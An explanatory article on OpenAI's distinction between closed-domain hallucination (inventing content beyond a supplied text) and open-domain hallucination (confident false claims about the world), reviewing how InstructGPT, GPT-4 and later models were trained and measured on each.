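# Closed-domain and open-domain hallucination in OpenAI's taxonomy

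## What do closed-domain and open-domain hallucination mean?

In research on language models, hallucination means fluent output that the model has made up. OpenAI divides it into two types. A closed-domain hallucination is content that a model makes up when told to use only a given text, such as a detail in a summary that is not in the original article. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to any supplied text. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's 2023 report on the risks of GPT-4 and the company's efforts to reduce them, defines both types in a footnote. The closed-domain type is older and comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a family of models it described in 2022.

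### Language models and their training

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The user's input is the prompt. Some prompts are bare questions, such as who built the Statue of Liberty. Others include a document for the model to work from, such as a news article to summarize, and that supplied text is the context. (Many authors use "context" for everything in the prompt. Here it means only the supplied text.)

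A model can therefore draw on the context and on whatever its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, have retained from the training data. Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, follow earlier work in calling these contextual and parametric knowledge.

OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, which learned by predicting the next token of text from the internet. This training rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true, and does not teach a model to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tried to address this. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, and trained the model further in three steps.

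The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labellers wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts in all.

The second step produces a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers. Every ranking breaks down into comparison pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, r. Its estimate of the chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

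P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability it gives to the choices labellers made.

In the third step, the fine-tuned model answers about 31,000 new prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then shifts the model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the model close to the SFT version, because optimizing too strongly for the score can lead it to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). GPT-4 also went through RLHF after its initial training on internet text.

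In these steps, labellers' judgement is the only check on whether a statement matches the world or the context. If labellers miss an invented claim, the answer containing it can score as well as an accurate one. The later steps also add little knowledge. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, OpenAI said these later steps used less than 2% as much compute and data as the initial training and had limited ability to teach the model anything new.

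### The two definitions

Following earlier research, the system card defines hallucination in general as producing "content that is nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". It acknowledges in a footnote that the word may suggest a human mind and mislead people about how models learn. The two types differ in what one checks the output against.

A closed-domain hallucination occurs when someone tells a model to use only the information in a given context, but the model "makes up extra information that was not in that context". The instruction can be implicit. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a summary of an article, which implies that the article is the only source. Without such a restriction, there is no closed-domain hallucination, even if the user has supplied text. For example, a user who supplies an article about volcanoes and asks what else to read on the subject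 wants the model to go beyond the article.

An open-domain hallucination occurs when the model "confidently provides false information about the world" without referring to any supplied text, so its answer is checked against the facts. Because the answer must be both confident and false, "I don't know" does not count, and neither does a guess that happens to be right. The footnote does not specify how much hedging would keep a false answer from counting.

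The two definitions do not quite cover every case. Suppose the model answers the volcano question by recommending a book that does not exist. The closed-domain definition does not apply because the user never restricted the model to the article, but the open-domain definition does not fit neatly either, because the prompt included a context. The recommendation is probably best treated as open-domain, since the model did not take the title from the article or attribute it to that source.

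Ouyang and colleagues printed sample outputs that show both types of hallucination, although they did not label them this way. One prompt contained a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list made from it. InstructGPT's list called for 8 zucchini, a pound of ground beef and a quarter cup of ketchup, and began with an instruction to bake at 350° for 20 to 25 minutes. This fits the closed-domain definition because the recipe has none of those amounts and no oven temperature. GPT-3 gave an example of the open-domain type when it answered a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin and said that a pumpkin is a magnet strong enough to move metal objects.

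### Support and truth are separate questions

The amounts in the zucchini list may well be the ones a cook would use. That makes no difference to the classification, because the closed-domain definition does not mention truth at all. A made-up example shows how the two questions come apart. Suppose a user asks for a summary of this article, which contains a mistake:

*Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins walked on the surface and collected rocks.*

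In fact Collins stayed in orbit, and Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon with Armstrong. The table sorts four sentences that a summary might contain.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **In the article** | "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969." No hallucination. | "Michael Collins walked on the Moon." An error copied from the article, and not a closed-domain hallucination. |
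| **Not in the article** | "Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon." A closed-domain hallucination, although it is true. | "The crew spent a week on the Moon." A closed-domain hallucination that is also false. |

The sentence about Aldrin is hard to judge. A model that corrected the article from its parametric knowledge without saying so would give the reader better information about Apollo 11 but worse information about the article. Whether that helps depends on what the summary is for. An editor checking the article for mistakes needs to see Collins's name, while a pupil writing about the Moon landing would be better off with Aldrin's.

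The classification changes if the prompt doesn't include the article. If a user just asks who walked on the Moon during Apollo 11, the sentence about Aldrin is a correct answer and the one about Collins is an open-domain hallucination. Classifying a sentence therefore requires knowing the prompt as well as the sentence.

### From InstructGPT to GPT-4

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used "hallucination" in the narrower sense, to mean made-up information on closed-domain tasks. They describe these as tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, and their main example is summarization. Labellers marked each output yes or no for hallucination, and also marked it for things such as sexual content and harmful advice.

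The paper treats this as one of two measures of truthfulness. The other is TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure honesty, but that would mean comparing a model's output with its beliefs, which they saw no way to determine. They measured truthfulness instead, which they define as whether the model's statements about the world are true. The hallucination count fits that definition oddly, because it would include the true sentence about Aldrin but not the false one about Collins. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures capture only a small part of truthfulness.

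The phrase "open-domain hallucination" does not appear in the 2022 paper, and the words "open domain" occur only in the titles of two works in its reference list. OpenAI's announcement similarly used separate terms, "imitative falsehoods" for the errors that TruthfulQA measures and "hallucinates" for making up facts in response to customers' prompts.

However, OpenAI was already asking labellers to watch for both faults. For the final evaluation, it instructed them to judge whether each output was helpful, truthful and harmless. The first example under "truthful" is that, on tasks like summarization, the output should use only information from the input and not invent details. The second is that an output should not state clearly false information about the world, such as that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. In another example, a user asks why Clinton went to jail. The output should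 reject the premise, and replying that the reason is "not totally clear" would be misleading.

The instructions cover some kinds of invention under a different heading, "helpful". For example, if a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the model should not make up the user's plans for next weekend. But if a user asks for an email to Socrates, the model may invent details.

The instructions don't directly address the choice between a summary that copies the article's mistake about Collins and one that silently corrects it. The closest rule covers outputs that are untruthful in different ways, for which labellers were to ask which output was more likely to harm the end user. These instructions were for evaluation. When the same workforce labelled the training data, they put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, so the instructions are better evidence of what OpenAI counted as a fault than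 of what the reward model learned.

In 2023, the system card mainly added a name. It extended "hallucination" to false claims about the world, called those open-domain hallucinations, and reported GPT-4's progress on the closed-domain and open-domain types separately.

### Other meanings of the same words

Not all later authors follow OpenAI's usage. Ridder and Schilling define a hallucination as a statement with no grounding in the model's knowledge, whether or not it is factually accurate. Their closed-domain type is close to OpenAI's, since it covers statements that the context does not support, but their open-domain type covers statements with no grounding in the model's parametric knowledge or training data. If a model repeats a popular myth that appeared many times in its training data, that is an open-domain hallucination under OpenAI's definition but not under theirs. Their definition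 is harder to apply, as they acknowledge, because developers often do not publish the training data.

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) uses a term closer to OpenAI's, "open-domain factual hallucinations", but applies it to claims that existing knowledge cannot verify as well as claims that conflict with it. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang et al. (2023) distinguish factuality from faithfulness without using the word "domain".

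The terms are more easily confused with their older meaning in research on question answering. There, a closed-domain system is limited to one subject area or knowledge base, such as a program that answers only questions about medicines, and an open-domain system takes questions on anything. That distinction is about the range of topics, while OpenAI's is about whether the model has to stick to a supplied text. If the medicines program invents a side effect from memory, with no document in the prompt, that is an open-domain hallucination in OpenAI's sense, however narrow the program's subject. If a general chatbot summarizes an article and adds a detail that is not in the article, that is a closed-domain hallucination, whatever the article is about.

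The InstructGPT paper shows how easily the meanings can be confused. It sorts customers' prompts into "open QA" and "closed QA", and most of its closed QA examples supply a text, such as a short story or a list of facts. But one is a multiple-choice question about the shape of the Earth. That prompt limits the possible answers without supplying a text, so a wrong choice would be a mistake about the world.

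When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI reported that its larger gain was in keeping to a supplied text. PC Gamer's *New ChatGPT bot is out, promises to hallucinate less* explained OpenAI's two terms with the question-answering definitions, which it took from the technology site ITNEXT. It therefore presented GPT-4 as having improved most on "closed topics", which implied that the model had become safer to consult within a narrow field. The article also described GPT-4 as "29% better" than its predecessor, although OpenAI's figures were differences in percentage points.

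## How did OpenAI measure and reduce closed-domain hallucination?

OpenAI relied on people to spot closed-domain hallucinations when it tested InstructGPT. For GPT-4, it also used the model itself to check answers and make training data. The company reported a large improvement each time but published little detail to explain it.

### One yes/no label

From labellers' yes/no marks, Ouyang and colleagues report a hallucination rate on closed-domain tasks of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT.

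These are shares of outputs, not of sentences or claims. A summary with one invented date counts the same as one with six invented quotations, and a long output has more chances of a "yes" than a short one.

The sample was probably a few hundred prompts. The test set had 3,196 prompts, and 11.8% of them, or about 377, carried a closed-domain tag. This is an estimate because OpenAI changed its annotation questions during the project, so some prompts lack answers to some questions. If labellers judged one output per prompt from each model, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) would be about 4 percentage points for InstructGPT and 5 for GPT-3. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

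The gap is harder to interpret because OpenAI pooled the results from three sizes of InstructGPT, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. It had too little data to separate them, so the 21% is not the rate for the largest model. To save money, OpenAI also had only one labeller judge most comparisons. Labellers agreed about 73% of the time on which answer was better, but their agreement on whether a detail was made up could be higher or lower.

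The prompts may also have favoured InstructGPT. They came from customers who were using an earlier version of it and wrote their requests as instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues think probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, GPT-3 answered a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with a list of similar requests, such as "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." If GPT-3 did the same when asked for a summary, its output would contain plenty that was not in the article, but it would not be a failed summary in the usual sense. Some of the 41% may come from outputs like this.

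### Supervised fine-tuning alone did better

A chart in OpenAI's announcement supports the common report that InstructGPT hallucinated more after RLHF than a model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. The chart's rates, again pooled across sizes, are 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The InstructGPT figure is lower than the paper's 21%, and neither document explains why. On either figure, the SFT model hallucinated less than half as often as InstructGPT.

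The paper also has results from two standard reading tests, SQuADv2 and QuAC, in which the model must answer from a supplied paragraph. If the paragraph lacks the answer, the model should say so. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer.

| | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain hallucination, all sizes (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
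| SQuADv2, largest size, no worked examples (higher is better) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 59.9 |
| QuAC, largest size, no worked examples (higher is better) | 42.6 | 45.2 | 41.6 |

The reading tests show a different pattern from the first row. GPT-3 did best on SQuADv2, although labellers had marked it as hallucinating far more often than the other two models. One reason may be that F1 penalizes wordy answers. If the reference answer is "25 to 44", a full sentence containing those words scores lower than the phrase alone, even if nothing in the sentence is made up. The scores are therefore weak evidence for or against hallucination.

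The paper's summarization scores are even less useful. They measure overlap with a reference summary, so an invented detail may lower them only slightly. The results for news articles and Reddit posts are also identical in all twelve columns, which looks like a copying error.

The main remaining evidence is the labellers' judgements, which suggest that imitating human examples reduced closed-domain hallucination the most. They do not quite show that reinforcement learning then increased it, because the SFT model in the comparison was not the model that RLHF started from. OpenAI trained the comparison model on the example answers for 16 passes, but trained the RLHF starting model for only two and mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text. The starting model may already have hallucinated more often than the comparison model, which did so 7.8% of the time.

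### What could explain the difference

Answer length is one plausible cause. The example answers for labeller-written prompts, which made up most of the SFT data, averaged only 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer. A model that imitates them will tend to be brief. In a separate test of toxic language, the SFT model was the least toxic but also the least preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues thought it might be producing "very short or degenerate responses".

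A simple calculation shows how much length could matter. Suppose each sentence has the same chance, p, of containing an invention, independently of the others. The chance that an answer of n sentences contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 4%, the result is 7.8% for a two-sentence answer and 18.5% for a five-sentence one. These numbers are chosen to resemble OpenAI's, so they aren't evidence about InstructGPT. But a model could double its hallucination rate by writing longer answers, even if p stayed the same. Testing this would require a count of inventions per sentence, which a yes/no label on the whole output can't provide.

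*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a later study of methods for learning from human feedback, also found that outputs often became much longer after training with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used. People preferred the longer answers, but the models still hallucinated, and it was unclear whether faithfulness had improved.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model, rewarding each answer for the share of items it satisfied on a checklist, or rubric. The resulting model wrote much longer answers than the SFT version and failed more often on the items that required it to avoid hallucination. The paper gives a figure of "about 2%", apparently for the increase. It attributes the increase to the model adding material to satisfy more of the checklist and making some of it up.

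The same study tried penalizing the length of the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Reasoning fell to about half the SFT model's length, while answers stayed about 18% longer than the SFT model's. The overall score dropped from 24.6 to 20.9, below the SFT model's 22.8. Shortening the reasoning therefore lowered the score, but this result doesn't show whether shorter answers would have contained fewer inventions.

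Another possible cause is the reward model, which was trained on labellers' rankings of answers. Labellers put helpfulness first, so a fuller summary with an invented detail could rank above a sparse but accurate one. The reward model also predicted their choices imperfectly. In a test with reward models trained on different groups of labellers, the models predicted the preferences of their own group about 72% of the time. By contrast, a labeller writing an example summary has the article in front of them and little reason to add to it.

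The mix of tasks may also have contributed. Closed-domain prompts made up 27.4% of the tagged SFT training data but 19.4% of the reward model's. The reinforcement learning prompts had a similar mix of task types to the reward model's, so that stage probably trained the model proportionally less on keeping to a given text than SFT did.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily increase hallucination. In OpenAI's chart, InstructGPT scored about twice as high as the SFT model on TruthfulQA, which supplies no source text. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination, with a reward based on a model's internal activity. In a test that covered both how often the model hallucinated and how it dealt with its hallucinations, an SFT model's overall reduction was more than three times worse. The comparison used only one run of the SFT model and was not specific to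 answers based on a supplied text, but it suggests that the result depends heavily on whether the reward penalizes made-up information.

### GPT-4's 29-point gain

OpenAI measured closed-domain hallucination in GPT-4 with human evaluations and with GPT-4 itself as a "zero-shot classifier", meaning that it was given an instruction and an answer to judge, but no examples of correct judgements. On these internal tests, the released version of GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than OpenAI's latest GPT-3.5 model at the time at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations.

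The system card gives no absolute rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If the score is the share of answers without a hallucination, GPT-3.5 might have hallucinated in 40% of answers and GPT-4 in 11%, a cut of nearly three-quarters. Or the rates might have been 70% and 41%, a cut of about two-fifths. Both are gains of 29 points, but GPT-4 would be much less useful in the second case to someone who needed reliable summaries.

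It is also unclear how much of the gain came from training aimed at hallucination. GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 in many other respects, and OpenAI did not publish a closed-domain score for GPT-4 without that training. Its published before-and-after result for the hallucination work was on TruthfulQA.

An outside test, *HALoGEN* (2025), found a smaller difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It compared 14 models, all now old, on tasks that included summarization and simplification. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were "comparably factual" overall on tasks that called for an answer, though GPT-4 was better at refusing when it should. The overall result also covers tasks with no supplied text, such as writing code, so it does not contradict OpenAI's figure. But it is a reason not to assume the 29-point gain would carry over to other tests.

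*HALoGEN* also found that models ranked similarly on summarization and simplification. A summarization test therefore probably gives some indication of how well a model keeps to the source in other closed-domain tasks. Rankings varied more between different kinds of task.

### Training data made by GPT-4

To reduce closed-domain hallucination, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce comparison pairs for the reward model. This was practical because everything needed to check the answer was already in the prompt. The process has five steps:

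1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 reads the prompt and the answer and lists every hallucination. If it finds none, the process moves on without making a pair.
3. GPT-4 reads the prompt, the answer and the list, and rewrites the answer without the hallucinations.
4. GPT-4 checks the new answer in the same way.
5. If the check finds nothing, OpenAI keeps the original and the new answer as a comparison pair, with the new one marked as better. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

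OpenAI then added these pairs to the reward model's other training data, so that RLHF would favour answers like the rewritten ones.

An invented example shows what a pair might look like. Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of this article:

*Eastbrook council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street pool in September. Repairs would cost £400,000. Councillor Jane Reed opposed the closure.*

GPT-4's first answer is "Eastbrook council voted 6–3 to close the 50-year-old Mill Street pool, which needs £400,000 of repairs." The article gives neither the vote count nor the pool's age. If GPT-4 lists both as hallucinations, it might rewrite the answer as "Eastbrook council voted to close the Mill Street pool, which needs £400,000 of repairs." GPT-4 finds no hallucinations in the second check, so OpenAI keeps the two answers as a pair.

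The two answers are almost the same apart from the hallucinations, so comparing them gives the reward model a clear training signal. Separately written answers may also differ in length, tone and coverage, and a labeller's ranking does not show which difference decided it.

However, the quality of this training data depends on GPT-4's checks. Suppose GPT-4 notices the vote count but misses the pool's age. The rewritten answer then reads: "Eastbrook council voted to close the 50-year-old Mill Street pool, which needs £400,000 of repairs." If the second check also misses the age, the preferred answer contains a hallucination. OpenAI describes the new answers as free of hallucinations "according to GPT-4", which allows for this kind of error.

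The damage here is limited because the age appears in both answers. The reward model learns from the difference between their scores, so the pair does little to encourage or discourage inventing a pool's age. A new error in the rewrite would be worse. If GPT-4 replaced "voted 6–3" with "voted narrowly", which the article doesn't support either, and the check missed it, the pair would teach the reward model to prefer a vague invention to a precise one.

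GPT-4 can also make the opposite mistake and flag a fact that is in the article. If it wrongly listed the repair cost as a hallucination, the rewrite would drop it, and the reward model would learn to give a higher score to a summary that left out a supported fact. Training on many pairs like this could make a model less informative.

Repeating the process creates more chances to fix an answer, but also more chances to pass a bad one. Suppose every rewrite kept the same hallucination and each check had a 10% chance of missing it. At least one of five checks would miss it 41% of the time. This is a pessimistic case, since each rewrite is supposed to remove whatever the last check found.

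The process also teaches nothing about inventions that GPT-4 misses completely. If the first check finds no problem, there is no pair.

### How reliable is a model as a judge?

A judge of this kind has a recall, the share of real hallucinations that it finds, and a precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Low recall leaves hallucinations in the preferred answers, while low precision removes facts that belong there.

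Later work at OpenAI suggests that it is hard for a model to catch more bugs while also making up fewer problems. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code produced by ChatGPT. In one experiment, a person inserted a bug into some code and then compared several critiques, so they could easily tell which ones had caught it. For naturally occurring bugs, human trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, partly because CriticGPT made up problems less often.

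The system still invented some problems. OpenAI could make it search harder for bugs, but had to balance this against the number of invented problems. The 63% figure comes from code, so it is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 checked summaries. The trade-off probably applies to summaries too, since a checker that flags every doubtful phrase will catch more inventions but also flag more statements that the source supports.

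A judge's mistakes also affect the measured hallucination rate. Let h be the true share of answers with a hallucination, r the share of those that the judge flags, and f the share of clean answers that it flags by mistake. The rate it reports is:

r × h + f × (1 − h)

Suppose GPT-4 flags 80% of the answers that contain hallucinations (r) and 5% of those that don't (f). A model that hallucinates in 50% of its answers would then have a measured rate of 42.5%, and one that hallucinates in 20% would have a measured rate of 20%, so the real gap of 30 points would shrink to 22.5. If GPT-4 judged both models' answers equally well, errors like these would make OpenAI's 29-point gain an underestimate.

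But GPT-4 may have been worse at judging its own answers than GPT-3.5's, because whatever led it to invent a detail might also lead it to accept that detail when checking. Suppose both models have a true hallucination rate of 40%, and the judge catches 80% of GPT-3.5's bad answers but only 50% of GPT-4's. With f still at 5%, the reported rates would be 35% and 23%, so GPT-4 would appear 12 points better even though the true rates are equal.

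Using GPT-4 for both training and testing adds to this risk. If GPT-4 regularly misses one kind of hallucination, the training pairs will not discourage it and the automatic test will not count it. Human evaluators could catch such errors, but OpenAI reported a single figure for the improvement, without separating their results from GPT-4's.

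## How did OpenAI measure and reduce open-domain hallucination?

An open-domain answer has no supplied text to check it against, so OpenAI had to find the correct answers elsewhere. For InstructGPT, it used a published set of questions. For GPT-4, it also collected mistakes that people reported in real use. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in 2026.

### Two scores on TruthfulQA

OpenAI had people rate InstructGPT's and GPT-3's answers to the questions in TruthfulQA. Ouyang and colleagues report the share that were truthful and the share that were both truthful and informative.

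For example, one question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. "No" repeats a common falsehood and fails on both truthfulness and informativeness. "I have no comment" is truthful because it contains nothing false, but it isn't informative. "Yes" passes on both. If truthfulness were the only score, a model could get full marks by declining every question.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the result in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in their results section they call the improvements "small but significant". These could both be accurate if GPT-3 scored low. For example, a rise from 10% to 20% doubles the score but adds only 10 points. The two phrases may also refer to different model sizes or prompts. Size mattered, because the smallest InstructGPT model,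 with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size.

Part of the gap comes from how the questions were chosen. TruthfulQA includes some questions because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage. On the other questions, InstructGPT still did better, but its lead was a couple of percentage points smaller.

OpenAI also tried a prompt that told the models to reply "I have no comment" when they weren't certain. With this prompt, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods, and GPT-3 was worse at this. The larger InstructGPT models also did better than GPT-3 without the instruction.

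### A test built from reported mistakes

TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, which are only some of the false claims a chatbot might make. To test GPT-4 more broadly, OpenAI collected real-world data that people had flagged as not factual, reviewed it, and created a "factual" set for it where possible. OpenAI judged models' answers against this set, which also helped human evaluators.

The system card gives no examples, but the process might work like this. A user asks ChatGPT when a bridge opened, gets the answer 1931 and flags it as wrong. A reviewer finds in the town's records that it opened in 1928, and this date goes into the factual set. If GPT-4 later answers 1928, it passes. If the reviewer can't find a reliable date, there is no factual answer to test against.

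A test like this probably misses many errors. People who ask about an unfamiliar subject often won't notice a plausible mistake, so they won't flag it. The condition "where possible" also leaves out claims that reviewers could not confirm or refute.

Testing models on questions that an older model got wrong can also favour a newer model. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, including 8 that both get wrong. If the test consists of the older model's 20 mistakes, the newer model gets 12 right. The older model gets none right if it repeats its answers, even though the two are equally accurate on the full 100. OpenAI took training data from earlier models such as ChatGPT, and if its test data came from them too, this could explain some of GPT-4's measured gain.

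### The 19-point gain

On OpenAI's internal tests, the released version of GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the same figure for nine "adversarially-designed" factuality tests, meaning tests designed to be difficult for models. The tests cover learning, technology, writing, history, maths, science, recommendations, code and business, and GPT-4 improved on all nine. The two figures probably come from the same tests, although OpenAI doesn't confirm this in either source.

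A perfect score on the nine tests means the model's answers agreed with people's ideal responses to every question. This is slightly different from avoiding hallucination, because an answer of "I don't know" may fail to match an ideal response of "1928" but is not a false claim about the world.

The technical report's bar chart of the results has no numbers on the bars, but the scores might be inferred from another OpenAI claim. According to Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023), OpenAI said that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual responses. If that describes the same tests, the 19-point difference is 40% of GPT-3.5's score. GPT-3.5 would then have scored 47.5%, and GPT-4 would have scored 66.5%, still failing about a third of the questions.

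Axios also reported that in a test by NewsGuard, a service that rates news sites, GPT-4 was more likely than GPT-3.5 to spread misinformation when prompted to. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI tested whether the model gave correct answers, and a model that answers questions correctly may still write a false story on request.

OpenAI's published figures don't show whether it had more success with closed-domain or open-domain hallucination. The gain was 29 points for closed-domain and 19 for open-domain, but the two figures come from different tests. OpenAI designed the factuality tests to be hard and published almost nothing about the closed-domain prompts. It also left out the starting rates for both. If the closed-domain rate fell from 70% to 41% and the open-domain rate from 30% to 11%, GPT-4 would have eliminated about 41% of closed-domain hallucinations and 63%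 of open-domain ones. Other starting rates could reverse that order.

### Why the training data differed

OpenAI also trained GPT-4's reward models on ChatGPT data that users had flagged as not factual, along with new labelled comparisons. In the bridge example, a comparison pair might consist of the answers "1931" and "1928", with the second marked as better. The system card does not give the number of comparisons, describe how labellers checked the facts, or state whether OpenAI kept the flagged training data separate from the test data.

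For closed-domain hallucination, GPT-4 produced the comparison pairs itself by listing its own hallucinations and removing them. OpenAI doesn't say why it used different methods for the two types, but it was probably because they need different evidence. GPT-4 could check a summary line by line because the article was in the prompt. To check the date of a bridge, it would have had to rely on the same parametric knowledge that had produced the answer.

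A user's flag adds information from outside the model, but the user may be mistaken, and the flag may not include the right answer. That would explain why OpenAI needed people to review the flagged data and label comparisons.

Even accurate labels have a limited effect. The bridge pair might teach the reward model one date, but that won't help it score a date for another bridge it has learned nothing about. The pair could help more if it taught a general habit, such as being less specific when the answer is obscure. That depends on how labellers rank "I don't know" against a wrong date, which the system card doesn't cover.

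### TruthfulQA scores doubled

OpenAI reported that its work on both types of hallucination raised accuracy on TruthfulQA to about 60%, from 30% for "an earlier version", which it doesn't identify. In the technical report, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test before RLHF and much better afterwards, so the earlier version may have been GPT-4 without RLHF. If so, the 30-point gain would come from all of GPT-4's RLHF, and the part aimed at hallucination might account for only some of it.

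These scores are not comparable with InstructGPT's, because GPT-4 took a multiple-choice version of the test and could not gain marks by declining to comment. OpenAI printed two of the questions, one with three options and one with four. Random guessing on questions like these would be right between a quarter and a third of the time, so a score of 30% may be little better than chance.

GPT-4 got the question about the old dog right but the other one wrong. When asked for the surname of an American guitarist and singer called Elvis who was "son of an actor", it chose Presley instead of Perkins.

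GPT-4 may also have seen some of the questions before. OpenAI says in a footnote that it did not check the RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions. The test was public and deals with popular myths, which users might ask ChatGPT about and then flag. If some of its questions were in the training data, GPT-4 could have learned those answers without becoming more truthful in general.

RLHF also made GPT-4 less well calibrated. Before RLHF, the model's calibration was good, meaning that answers to which it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points before RLHF to 7.4 points afterwards. Confidence here is the probability that the model assigns to each option, and its wording may sound more or less confident. Poorer calibration still leaves the model with a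 less reliable basis for deciding whether to answer at all.

### Why models guess

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual way of scoring models encourages hallucination. During the initial training on text, models learn spelling well because it follows regular patterns. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so if it appears rarely in the training data, a model has no reliable way to work it out. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but most tests count only correct answers. A model that guesses a birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while one that abstains has none.

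OpenAI illustrates this with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions as possible correctly while making as few errors as possible, so OpenAI records abstentions separately from wrong answers. The table combines the 2025 figures for two small models with results for two larger ones from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). None of the models could search the web. The larger models' abstention rates are calculated by subtracting the percentages of right and wrong answers from 100%, and the last column is also calculated from the published figures.

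| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, among questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |

o4-mini is two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The newer model seems to have abstained mainly where it would have been wrong, since it answered about half as many questions and lost very little accuracy. More than half of the answers it gave were still wrong. Between the two larger models, the error rate fell by only 6 points, 5 of which came from abstention.

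OpenAI's proposed solution is to penalize confident errors more than uncertainty. In a simple version, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with a penalty of 3 points, only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

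A penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking of the two small models, with gpt-5-thinking-mini scoring 20.7 out of 100 and o4-mini 20.25. With a 1-point penalty, they would score −4 and −51, respectively.

OpenAI argues that adding a few tests of this kind won't be enough while the most widely used tests still reward guessing. It also rejects the idea that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can always abstain. A model can indeed do so, but one that abstained on everything would be useless. The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used, since an error about drug doses does more harm than one in a pub quiz.

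### Testing with and without web search

ChatGPT can now search the web, which gives it another way to avoid errors. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5 system card that it trained the models to browse well and, because many developers use them without browsing, to make fewer mistakes when relying on their own knowledge.

One test gave models browsing access and prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A separate model with web access checked the answers for factual errors. The share of claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of answers with at least one major error was 78% lower. InstructGPT's yes/no label gave longer answers more chances to fail. Measuring the share of claims with errors avoids this problem, but a model can lower that share by padding an answer with easy, true statements.

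Human reviewers agreed with the grader's judgements 75% of the time. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the reviewers did.

For a second group of tests, OpenAI used public sets of prompts for biographies or detailed explanations. o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, then searched the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. This resembles how GPT-4 had checked its own summaries, but with web pages instead of the article. OpenAI ran these tests with browsing on and off, and gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 in both settings, so the improvement didn't come only from browsing.

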